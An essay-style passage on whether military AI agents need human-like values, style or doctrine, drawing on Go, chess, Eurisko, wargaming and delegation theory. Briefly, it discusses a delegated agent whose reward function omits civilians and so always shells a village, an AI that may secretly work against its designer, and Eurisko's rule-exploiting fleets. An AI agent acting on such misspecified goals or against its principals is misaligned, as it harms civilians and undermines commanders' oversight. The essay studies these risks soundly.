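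A good track record seems to have mattered little in Hanabi, but people played only three or four games with each partner, which may be too few to tell skill from the luck of the cards. After 50 exercises, an officer would have a much better idea of whether an agent wins. The triage dilemmas had no right answers, so track records could not have affected those results in the same way.

People also sometimes avoid an algorithm simply because it is a machine, even when it outperforms humans. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews research finding that the aversion is especially strong for moral decisions, including military ones, and can persist when the machine's decision turns out well. The triage trials that hid the machine's identity could not measure this aversion. A commander would know that a machine wrote her plan,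 so the preference for aligned machines might be weaker in practice, or hidden by a general refusal to delegate.

The Hanabi results give some reason to doubt that this aversion is always large. Attig and colleagues told players whether their partner had been human, then asked for ratings. Players still rated the rule-based agent within half a point of the human partner. They seemed to object much more to the learned agent's play than to playing with a machine.

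Hüholt and Szech's own experiments found the opposite of aversion. The researchers gave 5,639 people a choice between two real charitable donations, one to protect one child from malaria and the other to provide vitamin supplements for seven children. People could decide for themselves or delegate the choice. They delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person.

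Trust was probably not the main reason people delegated. The researchers found signs that people were shifting responsibility, and that they rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it. An officer might likewise delegate a decision about sacrificing scouts because she doesn't want to make it herself. U.S. Army doctrine would still hold her responsible for the result, but she may feel relieved anyway. High rates of delegation are therefore poor evidence of trust unless researchers also check why people delegate.

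Shared values are a better reason to delegate than resemblance, though they don't have to match perfectly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Handing over one battle requires much less agreement than trusting an agent with every kind of problem, which would call for almost perfectly shared values.

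Suppose the officer at the bridge values taking it at 10 points and each platoon lost at −2. Her own plan would succeed 60 per cent of the time and lose one platoon on average, so it is worth $6 - 2 = 4$. An agent that cares less about losses has a plan that would succeed 80 per cent of the time and lose 1.5 platoons on average, which is worth $8 - 3 = 5$ on her scale. She does better by delegating even though the agent doesn't share her values. If the agent's plan lost 2.5 platoons on average, it would be worth only 3, and she should keep the decision. To decide whether to delegate, she needs good estimates of both the plan's losses and its chance of success.

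### Which kind of likeness earns trust?

Of the four meanings of "human-like", *same values* has the best support as a cause of trust. The evidence comes mainly from triage, and the effect on trust ratings is small. Triage also makes *same values* hard to separate from *same decisions*. If a medic and a machine both give priority to the medic's unit, they will usually choose the same patient. She may then trust the machine because it shares her values or because it made the choice she would have made. Smith and colleagues tested agreement with people's own choices, so their result fits either explanation.

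Officers with the same tolerance for losses can choose different routes in battle. Evaluators in the Air Force's DASH experiments also approved many plans that no person had proposed. An officer might still be more comfortable with a plan that matches what they would have chosen.

The evidence for *same style* is mixed. People preferred SmartBot, which used common human conventions, in 2021, but the off-belief agents later did well without imitating anyone. Neither of Siu and colleagues' studies tests human style directly, because they could not include agents trained to imitate people, which the developers had not released. The Diplomacy experts who preferred Diplodocus as a partner also thought it was the strongest player, so their preference may reflect its strength rather than its style. Style probably matters most when a person has to coordinate with the agent during the fight, and it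 may help by making the agent easier to interpret.

There is hardly any evidence on whether *conformity to doctrine* earns trust. Cohn and colleagues included "orthodoxy" among the attributes in a small internal test, but only to check their scoring method. The only other source is the U.S. Army's view of how shared doctrine builds trust between officers.

An experiment with four plans for the bridge could separate the effect of similar values from that of similar decisions. Two plans would follow the officer's preferred route and two another. On each route, one plan would accept her usual level of losses and the other twice as many. All four would have the same chance of success. If officers chose mainly by route, designers would have a reason to imitate human manoeuvres. If they chose mainly by losses, designers could leave the manoeuvres to the agent and concentrate on getting its priorities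 right. The triage results make the second outcome somewhat more likely, but the medics were choosing between patients and never had to judge an unfamiliar route to a shared destination.

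## Do experts adopt strategies that no human would have invented?

The main argument against requiring learned strategies to resemble human ones comes from Black and Darken (2024), who want an agent that can think of plans that officers with similar careers would all miss. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that nobody can draw up "a list of things that would not occur to him". An agent without the officers' training might think of some of those things. In a companion paper, Black and Darken say they want such an agent to advise military planners, so an officer would still choose whether to use its ideas.

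Requiring strategies to resemble human ones could exclude valuable moves, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. A filter that allowed only moves favoured by at least one player in a hundred would have blocked it.

The argument is a reason not to require an agent to make the same decisions as a human, fight in the same style or conform to doctrine, but it is no reason to want an agent with different values. An officer can welcome a route to the bridge that she would never have thought of and still insist that it lead to no more deaths than she would accept.

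Black and Darken infer from officers' shared careers that they think alike, but don't measure whether they do. An agent also has its own blind spots, which come from its simulator and training opponents. Board games offer an easier way to check whether experts gain from unfamiliar machine play, because there are records from before and after the machines arrived.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

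AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing itself. Comparable programs became freely available in 2017, and Go professionals began to train with them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined how their play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*).

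They judged each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If $w_{AI}$ is the estimated chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move, and $w_{H}$ is the chance after the move the professional played, both in per cent, then the quality of the human move is

$$100 - (w_{AI} - w_{H})$$

A move that cuts a player's chances from 55 to 52 per cent therefore scores 97. The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every previous game in their collection. The sooner that move came, the more novel they counted it.

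Quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before that, they had tended to leave them later and later, because each year's games added to the stock of known sequences.

New moves improved most. Moves that first departed from a known sequence improved by about 1.11 percentage points, while other moves improved by about 0.60. Before the programs arrived, a departing move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was still 0.09 points worse.

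Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had simply memorised the machine's moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, and when the researchers removed these, they found that the other 60 per cent had improved too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences by move 21. It rose as well in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help. They also added to the collection 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before the superhuman programs appeared. If players had been copying new ideas from such games, many of their departures would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

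These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they can't measure how much of the improvement came from copying and how much from new thinking. They would count a player as differing from KataGo even if she had copied its second choice or another program's first choice. She might also have applied a general idea from the program, such as when to abandon a weak group of stones, in a position it had never shown her, which is a kind of copying but also what most people would call learning.

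A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't by itself show that the programs caused the change, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides further evidence. Korean Army Go players had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones, so generals, who tend to be older, may be harder to influence.

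### How much did the professionals change?

Players can make better moves without adopting a new way of playing. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that Go programs had a modest, brief effect on openings. The mix of first and second moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level. When Beheim mapped games by their first 50 moves, no new cluster of openings appeared after AlphaGo. Human players had caused a much larger change in the early 1930s, when a few young professionals in Japan abandoned openings that had lasted for centuries.

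This fits the results of Shin and colleagues if professionals kept their familiar openings but changed how they continued them. Beheim suggests that humans and programs had already converged on similar openings. If so, Go players have had to accept fewer completely alien strategies than the excitement over move 37 implied.

Beheim also shows that experts don't always wait for evidence. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised the eighth move of one opening sequence. The move had been growing more popular and had a respectable record, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Some officers might likewise adopt or drop an agent's idea because a respected general had praised or criticised it.

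Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a change in "tension" that counting openings would not reveal. Tension is how much the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another, and it is high when one move can affect several fights at once. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point on the board, added a stone at random, and recorded which estimates moved together. Their measure of tension was the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links.

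Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a level close to that of strong programs. AlphaGo can't explain a rise that began eight years before its victory, although weaker Go programs were already improving by then. Professionals also didn't copy the programs' simpler habits. They already played closer to their previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than a mixed group of tournament programs did, and after 2016 they did both slightly more.

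The new style may also be harder for people to carry out. In positions where either side could still win, professionals after 2016 made a clear error on 4.4 per cent of moves, compared with 2.1 per cent for the tournament programs. The human rate approached 15 per cent late in the game, perhaps because of fatigue and time pressure. An artificial commander could likewise propose a plan with five linked attacks that would be excellent if it gave all the orders itself. A tired staff with bad radios would be right to reject that plan if it was too much for them to manage.

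Cerioli and colleagues also cite research that linked AI in board games to convergence on fewer patterns of play. This is a problem for the argument from novelty, because if every headquarters consulted the same agent, officers could end up thinking alike again, just overlooking different options than before.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Professional Go players worked out for themselves what to learn from Go programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, deliberately tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to people. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing itself, so its training resembled that of a battle agent that learns from reward alone.

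The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line that it had considered and rejected. Write $z_t^{+}$ for the network's internal activity at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ for its activity at the same step of the rejected one. A concept is then a list of weights $v$ that solves

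$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

The condition requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the preferred line as in the rejected one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, sets most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few features of the network.

Schut and colleagues kept only the candidate concepts that an early, weaker version of AlphaZero hadn't learned but could learn from examples. This removed at least 97.6 per cent of them. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates were left.

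Four grandmasters then took part. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions that illustrated three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

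| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before study | Matched AlphaZero after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from about 25 to 46 per cent. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One position shows what they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen several moves later and still stand better. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster had not seen how to combine them here. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called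 the bishop move "clever". AlphaZero's surprising moves often arranged familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, which probably made them easier to accept.

Four players is a very small sample, and no comparison group took the second test without studying AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 positions. At 0.32, the average gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

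The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's play, so it measured whether the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero in positions chosen to show its ideas. It did not measure whether they won more games afterwards or used the ideas in tournaments.

In the final round described in the preprint, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters fell back on strategies they knew better. An officer could likewise understand the reasoning behind an agent's plan, agree that it might work, and still order the attack she has practised.

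### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleet

A much older program, Eurisko, won with a strange strategy that people didn't want. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used it in 1981 to enter a tournament of *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a science-fiction wargame that resembles a naval battle. Players design fleets within a budget of a trillion credits and then fight one another. Eurisko did not use reinforcement learning. It worked with rules of thumb, tested fleets in simulated battles, and changed both the fleets and the rules according to the results.

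Most players built a modest number of large, mobile ships, as an admiral might. Eurisko's fleet consisted mainly of dozens of small, slow, heavily armed ships. It could lose many of them and still have enough guns to defeat the enemy, and it won the tournament. This was probably the winning "Martian" fleet that Petty gave as an example.

The organisers changed the rules for the following year, partly to reward mobility. Lenat ran the program again under the new rules, entered a different odd fleet and won again. The organisers then told him they would stop holding the tournament if he kept winning. He withdrew, and they gave him an honorary title.

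Eurisko's fleet beat the other players, so it clearly worked under the game's rules. But the organisers treated its success as a defect in the game, much as developers would treat an exploit in a simulator. That was reasonable, because a real navy might struggle to find crews for ships designed to be lost. Eurisko's victory is good evidence that a search can find winning strategies people overlook, but it does little to show that people will adopt them.

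Lenat did accept the fleets, and he had helped to make them. He regularly went through the program's results, threw out rules of thumb he thought were bad and promoted ones he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory. By the time of the tournament he had seen the fleet's ancestors fight many battles, while his opponents saw only the finished fleet.

### Why learning from a machine is harder in war

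The Go players and grandmasters had three advantages: their games end in undisputed results, anyone can replay a position against a free program as often as they like, and professionals could study a surprising move for months before risking a title on it. The Korean Army comparison suggests that access to a program matters, but no study has varied the other two conditions, so their importance is inferred from cases where adoption succeeded.

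War offers very little of this. Battles are rare, no two are alike, and officers argue for decades about why one side won. A commander who receives a strange plan hours before an attack has no time to get used to it. Black and Darken point out that competitive games have fixed rules and known variables, and that wargames neither predict nor fully reproduce reality.

A simulator's result can also be wrong, unlike a win at Go. Suppose one in ten of an agent's unfamiliar plans is better than the staff's own. In a simulator test, 90 per cent of the better plans pass, but so do 20 per cent of the others. Out of 100 plans, 27 would pass, but only 9 of those would be improvements. An officer who rejected all 27 because they looked odd would be right about 18 of them.

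Further tests can change those odds. If a second simulator has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, a plan that passes both has a 69 per cent chance of being better. If the plan then passes an equally reliable and independent field exercise, the chance rises to 91 per cent. But it doesn't rise if the second simulator shares the first one's flaw, or if the first one is simply run another thousand times.

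Repeated simulation still helps to show whether a plan won on merit or by luck. To tell a plan that wins 60 per cent of the time from one that wins 50 per cent, a staff would need nearly 400 battles with each. No army could hold that many field exercises, but a simulator can run that many battles overnight. Exercises can then check what the simulator may have got wrong, such as whether the tanks can get down the track in the dark. This is close to the advice Black and Darken take from the wargaming literature, to combine wargames with analysis, exercises, history and real experience.

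Armies also have time to study in peacetime. Officers could spend years playing against an agent, losing to its odd plans and then trying those plans themselves, as Go professionals did between tournaments. The Marine Corps's Mindgame tournament may show whether service members lose to unfamiliar play, but it would be more useful to check a year later whether the losers had started to play that way.

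Neither exercises nor simulations can show how the real enemy will respond to a strange plan. Eurisko won its second victory after the organisers had published the new rules and Lenat had run the program again, but a real enemy who has worked out how to beat such a plan won't reveal it beforehand.

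## Does the need for resemblance depend on what the agent is for?

How closely an agent needs to resemble people, and which people, depends on its job. If the agent only gives advice, an officer can reject a strange plan. If it is playing the enemy, she has to judge whether a real enemy would do the same. If it has authority to act and the radio is down, she may not learn of the plan until it has succeeded or failed.

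### Playing the enemy

During the Second World War, Admiral Chester Nimitz told his fleet's intelligence officer to think like Admiral Nagumo, who had commanded the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The U.S. Naval Institute's *War Gaming Must Get Red Right* uses this story to argue that creating a realistic opponent is a job for naval intelligence.

In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Sullivan (2024) describes leading the enemy side (Red) in nine US military wargames over five years. He bases his play on what intelligence officers know of the enemy's weapons, doctrine and past operations, and fights "in the style the adversary would undertake". He also explains Red's reasoning to the Blue players. Part of this job is to resemble enemy officers and follow enemy doctrine, so an agent that fought like an excellent American major would be unsuitable.

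US Army engineers have used reinforcement learning to produce opponents for a naval wargame. Rinaudo, Leonard and Morey (2024), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training*, say earlier work aimed to produce Red agents with "credible behavior". A companion report, *Enabling understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) agent wargaming decisions*, says the agent "credibly competes" against Blue agents. An agent can compete well without fighting like any real navy, so "credible" may mean little more than strong enough to be worth playing.

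Rinaudo and colleagues saw signs of mass and economy of force in their agents' play, which Boron and Darken's agents also learned in land combat. Armed forces around the world teach both principles, so seeing them is little evidence that Red fights like a particular enemy. The team also trained a Blue agent against a Red agent they had trained earlier, so Blue may have learned to beat habits that no human admiral has.

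A Chinese project aims at human likeness more directly. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that a "virtual commander" at China's National Defence University imitates human commanders' experience, thought patterns and personality, including their flaws. It has supreme command in large computer wargames but is confined to the laboratory. Jia Chenxing's team built it because their simulations had nobody to play the senior joint commander, and they made the work public in May 2024.

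EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* adds that users can adjust the virtual commander's character. It can fight like Peng Dehuai, an aggressive general who led Chinese forces in the Korean War, or like the more cautious Lin Biao. By default it is a calm, experienced strategist. The team also limited its memory, so it loses some knowledge when the memory is full.

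This commander stands in for China's own generals, and there is good reason to give it their limits, because a plan that works only when the commander remembers everything may fail under a real general. But it would be hard to check whether the imitation is accurate. Peng died in 1974 and fought only a few campaigns, whereas the chess models that imitate individual players learned from many recorded games.

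There is also a case for ignoring resemblance and making the opponent as hard to beat as possible. William McCarty-Little, who brought wargaming to the US Naval War College in the 1880s, wanted "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", ready to exploit any mistake. A Red modelled on the real enemy is only as accurate as the intelligence behind it. If analysts wrongly believe that the enemy never attacks at night, Blue will never practise against a night attack.

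Insisting on realism can also protect a bad plan. Sullivan says Blue players sometimes dismiss Red's moves by saying they "would never happen". His main example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a wargame meant to validate a new American way of fighting. Red, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, exposed flaws in the concept, and the organisers then reset the game and placed heavy constraints on Red.

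A made-up example shows when each kind of opponent is more useful. Suppose one Blue plan wins 80 per cent of the time against the enemy's usual defence but 30 per cent against the best possible defence. Another wins 60 per cent of the time against either. If $q$ is the probability that the enemy defends as usual, the specialised plan is better when

$$80q + 30(1-q) > 60$$

which means $q > 0.6$. A staff that is very sure of the enemy's habits should practise against a faithful imitation, while a staff that is only guessing should practise against the hardest opponent it can find.

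An agent may be hard to beat because it does things no real enemy could do. It might exploit a flaw in the simulator or give orders faster than any headquarters could. Even an opponent designed only to be hard to beat therefore needs the real enemy's weapons, sensors and delays, although it need not copy the enemy's habits.

Those habits may also become less human. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, cites an analysis of thousands of procurement requests which found that China's military is developing AI prototypes for many uses, including decision support. If an enemy staff takes advice from learning agents, a Red that fights in unfamiliar ways may represent that enemy more accurately than a human-like one.

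### Suggesting plans

When an agent only suggests plans, novelty is part of its value, and a person can stop a bad idea before it reaches the battlefield. Suppose the staff's own plan is worth 4 points. One in ten of the agent's plans is worth 8, and the other nine are worth −5. If the staff can tell which is which, they use the agent's plan one time in ten and their own otherwise, for an average of

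$$0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.4$$

If the agent could carry out its plans without asking, the average would be $0.1 \times 8 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.7$, so an agent that is mildly useful as an adviser would be very harmful as a commander.

The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* describes a November 2025 exercise in which student officers had an AI agent generate the enemy's reactions to their plans, then met to check its output. The college says the agent exposed blind spots in the plans. An implausible reaction would have wasted a few minutes of the students' discussion.

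The staff's ability to tell good plans from bad matters a great deal here, and it can fail. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which one team could consult the language model GPT-4o. The model's first recommendation did not allow for limited resources, but it looked sound and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the officers realised that the plan was flawed. One of them still deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game as a result of the episode.

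This is one anecdote about a language model, but the flawed plan got through because it looked reasonable. A stranger plan might have prompted the officers to check it sooner. Training an adviser to sound more like a staff officer could therefore make its mistakes harder to catch. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult the machine, which should help whether or not its plans look familiar.

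They also describe an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack in which neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan. They think generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with a model released in 2024 can't establish that, especially since the scenario didn't mention Taiwan either. But it does suggest that an adviser trained on human writing can share its users' blind spots. A reinforcement learning agent would also have missed Taiwan unless the simulator included it.

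An adviser can propose an unfamiliar plan, but it still has to present the plan in a familiar form that planners can use. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool that uses generative AI to help soldiers produce and compare plans. The Army tried it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. A reinforcement learning agent's raw output is a long series of orders to individual units, so a person or program would have to summarise it before a staff could compare it with other plans.

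### Deciding within delegated authority

The case for making an agent follow doctrine is strongest when the agent decides for itself, as it would if the officer put it in charge of the attack on the bridge and Red jammed the radios an hour later.

The battalion beside Blue now has to guess what Blue will do. If Blue fights by the book, the battalion can expect a pinning attack along the road and a flank march through the wood, and it can keep its own artillery off both routes, but it can't do this if the agent fights in its own way.

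Giving the agent the right values would not solve this problem. In an example from *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, a total of 6. If they took different roads, the total would be 8. Two agents commanding neighbouring companies could block the only fast road in the same way, even if each served its own commander perfectly. Shared rules about who uses which road prevent this.

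Commanders also need to be able to tell the agent what to do. *Communication Mission-Type Orders to Virtual Commanders* (Kleiner, Carey and Beach, 1998) proposed changing how the military writes operations orders so that simulated commanders could act on them. Mission-type orders state what a subordinate must achieve and let him decide how. In 2026 Amar Marathe, who manages COA-GPT for the Army Research Laboratory, still called communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. His team lets soldiers direct the software by drawing on a shared map. Doctrine gives officers common terms for giving orders, such as "fix" and "envelop", and an agent whose manoeuvres don't match any of them is harder to direct.

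Lost communications make the problem worse, because the agent then has only the intent it received beforehand. Wilcox and Metcalf explain that mission command, the US Army's approach, depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. They ask what happens when a subordinate's initiative in effect replaces the commander's goal with a new one, or needs troops from the reserve. A captain would probably see that he was exceeding his authority. An agent with the reward function from the bridge example would not even have the information that Blue must hold the bridge until morning.

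Finally, US Army doctrine would hold the officer responsible for the losses. If she loses a platoon in an orthodox attack, she can explain to an inquiry why she expected it to work. She would find it much harder to defend a manoeuvre that neither she nor anyone else at the inquiry understood.

China's military takes a similar position on responsibility. Lim searched its official newspaper for articles asserting that human commanders have the final say over AI and found 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025. One of the 2025 articles argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim cautions that the newspaper shows what the institution is willing to endorse, which may differ from what its officers believe.

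American rules on autonomous weapons also concern human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require that a person approve every shot or that the weapon fight as a person would.

An agent could meet most of these demands without human tactics. To operate safely beside other units, it has to keep to its assigned roads, stay within its boundaries and use the agreed signals. It can use any tactics inside its own area. The US Army gives people similar freedom, since only a few parts of its doctrine are binding.

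To take responsibility, the officer must understand the risks she is accepting, and the agent must weigh them roughly as she would. *Enabling understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) agent wargaming decisions* likewise expects that leaders who rely on agents will want to understand the agents' decisions. This is a weaker demand than wanting the agents to make the decisions the leaders would have made themselves, and explanations and tests might meet it.

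The weakness of this reply is that understanding a plan takes time, and nobody can ask the agent what it is doing once the radios fail. Even if the officer understood the plan at noon, the agent may have changed it by dusk. If the agent follows doctrine, other units can make a decent guess at what it is doing without an explanation. An agent that has to fight out of contact beside human units should therefore follow more of their conventions than one that commands only drones, away from them.

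### Weighing accuracy, values and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* shows how to calculate when an agent's accuracy and the range of actions open to it make up for a difference between its values and those of the person delegating to it. That person may be uncertain about all three. The calculation does not separately require human-like tactics.

Before the officer could delegate every possible decision, even to an agent that shared her values, she would have to trust its estimates totally. For any quantity $X$ and threshold $t$, this means

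$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is her expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's. In words, if she learns that the agent expects a plan to be worth at least 5 points, she must expect at least 5 too. If their values may differ, there is a further condition. Whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too.

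For delegating one kind of decision, the paper uses a scoring rule. It treats each decision as a gamble that the decision-maker can accept or reject, where rejecting is worth zero. There are two kinds of error, accepting a gamble that turns out badly and rejecting one that would have turned out well. The loss $L$ is the average cost of these errors to the officer, and the gain $G$ is the average value to her of the good gambles accepted. She should delegate if

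$$L_{\text{agent}} - G_{\text{agent}} \le L_{\text{self}} - G_{\text{self}}$$

Each side covers the decisions that the agent or the officer would actually face, so the agent's reach affects the result.

Suppose the officer at the bridge expects jamming at dusk. She can order the attack in advance or let the agent decide at the time. As before, she values the bridge at 10 points and each platoon lost at −2, while the agent counts a lost platoon as only −1. She knows how likely each kind of defence is, but only the agent will be close enough to see which one Blue faces.

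| Red's defence | Probability | Result of attacking | Worth to officer | Worth to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | Bridge taken, 1 platoon lost | 8 | 9 |
| Stubborn | 20% | Bridge taken, 6 platoons lost | −2 | 4 |
| Strong | 30% | Bridge not taken, 4 platoons lost | −8 | −4 |

If she decides in advance, she orders the attack, because it is worth 1.2 points on average. The agent attacks a weak or stubborn defence and holds back from a strong one. It makes one kind of mistake by her standards, losing six platoons to take the bridge.

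Now suppose the agent also controls the artillery, and half its decisions are whether to shell a village that may hold Red observers. Shelling is worth 2 points to the officer if no civilians are there and −20 if they are, and both are equally likely. The reward function leaves out civilians, so the agent always shells the village.

| Who decides | Loss | Gain | Loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
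| Officer, in advance | 2.8 | 4.0 | −1.2 |
| Agent, attack only | 0.4 | 4.0 | −3.6 |
| Agent, attack and artillery | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Lower numbers are better, so she should delegate the attack and keep control of the artillery herself. The agent has the same values in both cases, but they do far more harm when it controls the artillery.

If the agent's penalty for each lost platoon were worse than about −1.67, it would also hold back from the stubborn defence and make no errors by the commander's standards. But if the radios kept working and she could see what the agent sees, she would also make no errors and score −4.0. She should then keep the decision, since the agent's advantage was its information.

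The calculation can also account for harm caused by unfamiliar tactics. Suppose neighbouring units misread the agent's manoeuvres and Blue loses more troops as a result. The agent attacks 70 per cent of the time and averages 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the officer's advance order. The confusion would have to lose Blue about 3.4 points per attack, or 1.7 platoons, to cancel the agent's advantage. The extra losses might well be that high in a crowded battle, and doctrine would then be worth imposing.

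The scoring rule can mislead a cautious commander because it penalises missed opportunities twice. The score is loss minus gain, which equals the value of missed opportunities minus the average result, and lower is better. Suppose an agent recognises a weak defence only half the time and otherwise never attacks. It averages 2 points, which beats the officer's 1.2, yet it scores 0, which is worse than the officer's −1.2. When both would face the same decisions, the paper compares losses alone, which gives the right answer here (2.0 against 2.8). When they would face different decisions, the commander should also compare the average results.

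Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, reaches a stricter conclusion in a model with only two possible states of the world and two possible decisions. In that model, delegation is best if and only if the person delegating would make the same decision as the agent, given the agent's information. This condition is too strict when there are three kinds of defence, because the officer can disagree with the agent about one of them and still gain by delegating. But it is still right to compare the agent's order with the one the officer would give if she had the agent's information. An order that looks bizarre from headquarters may be what she would have ordered if she had been in the wood and seen Red's positions.

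All this assumes that the officer knows the agent's values. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies delegation to an AI that may be aligned with its designer or working against her. If nothing limits how well or badly the AI's choices could turn out, any improvement in the best case worsens the worst case by the same amount. With the artillery at the bridge, the trade-off is much worse. An agent that cared about civilians and could tell whether they were there would gain the officer an average of 1 point per decision about the village, while the agent that ignores them would lose her 9.

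## What could take the place of resemblance?

If an agent fights like a human captain, the officer in charge of it can use what she knows about captains to predict roughly what it will do and guess what will confuse it. If it fights in its own way, she needs another means of predicting its behavior and finding its weak points. She might use explanations, reviews of its past battles, tests designed to break it, or a written case that it is safe enough for a particular job.

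### Explaining the agent

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) explained the actions of agents that had learned to play MicroRTS, the small strategy game that the Dutch researchers used to test obedience to orders. They replayed recorded games, counted each side's units of each type, and used a statistical model to estimate how having more of one type changed the number of another, with the other counts held fixed. They drew an arrow between two types wherever the estimated effect was clearly different from zero. In one position, arrows ran from a Blue barracks to more Blue ranged units, and from those to fewer Red heavy units. This suggested a plan to build ranged units and use them against Red's heavy units, and a ranged unit did later destroy a heavy one.

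Eight experienced strategy-game players had to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight were right with the diagrams, but only four were right without them, even though they could look back at earlier positions and see scores for how much each feature mattered. The four players whose results differed all did better with the diagrams, but chance alone would make four differences go in the same direction about one time in eight, and Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. The players also rated their trust in the diagrams above 4 out of 5, but did not rate their trust in the alternative.

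The diagrams are meant to describe the agent's behaviour, not its reasoning. In a simplified version of the game, the method predicted the agent's actions correctly 86 per cent of the time. An officer would learn very little from counts of units about why her tanks had gone through the wood.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, answered a more useful question for her: what would the world have to look like for the agent to do what she expected? Some agents learn a model that predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$. The researchers trained a second model to run backwards:

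$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

This model takes the action a person expected and the result it should have had, and generates a picture of the state that would have led to both. If the officer asked why the tanks had stayed out of the wood, the model might show her the same map without the Red guns at the tree line.

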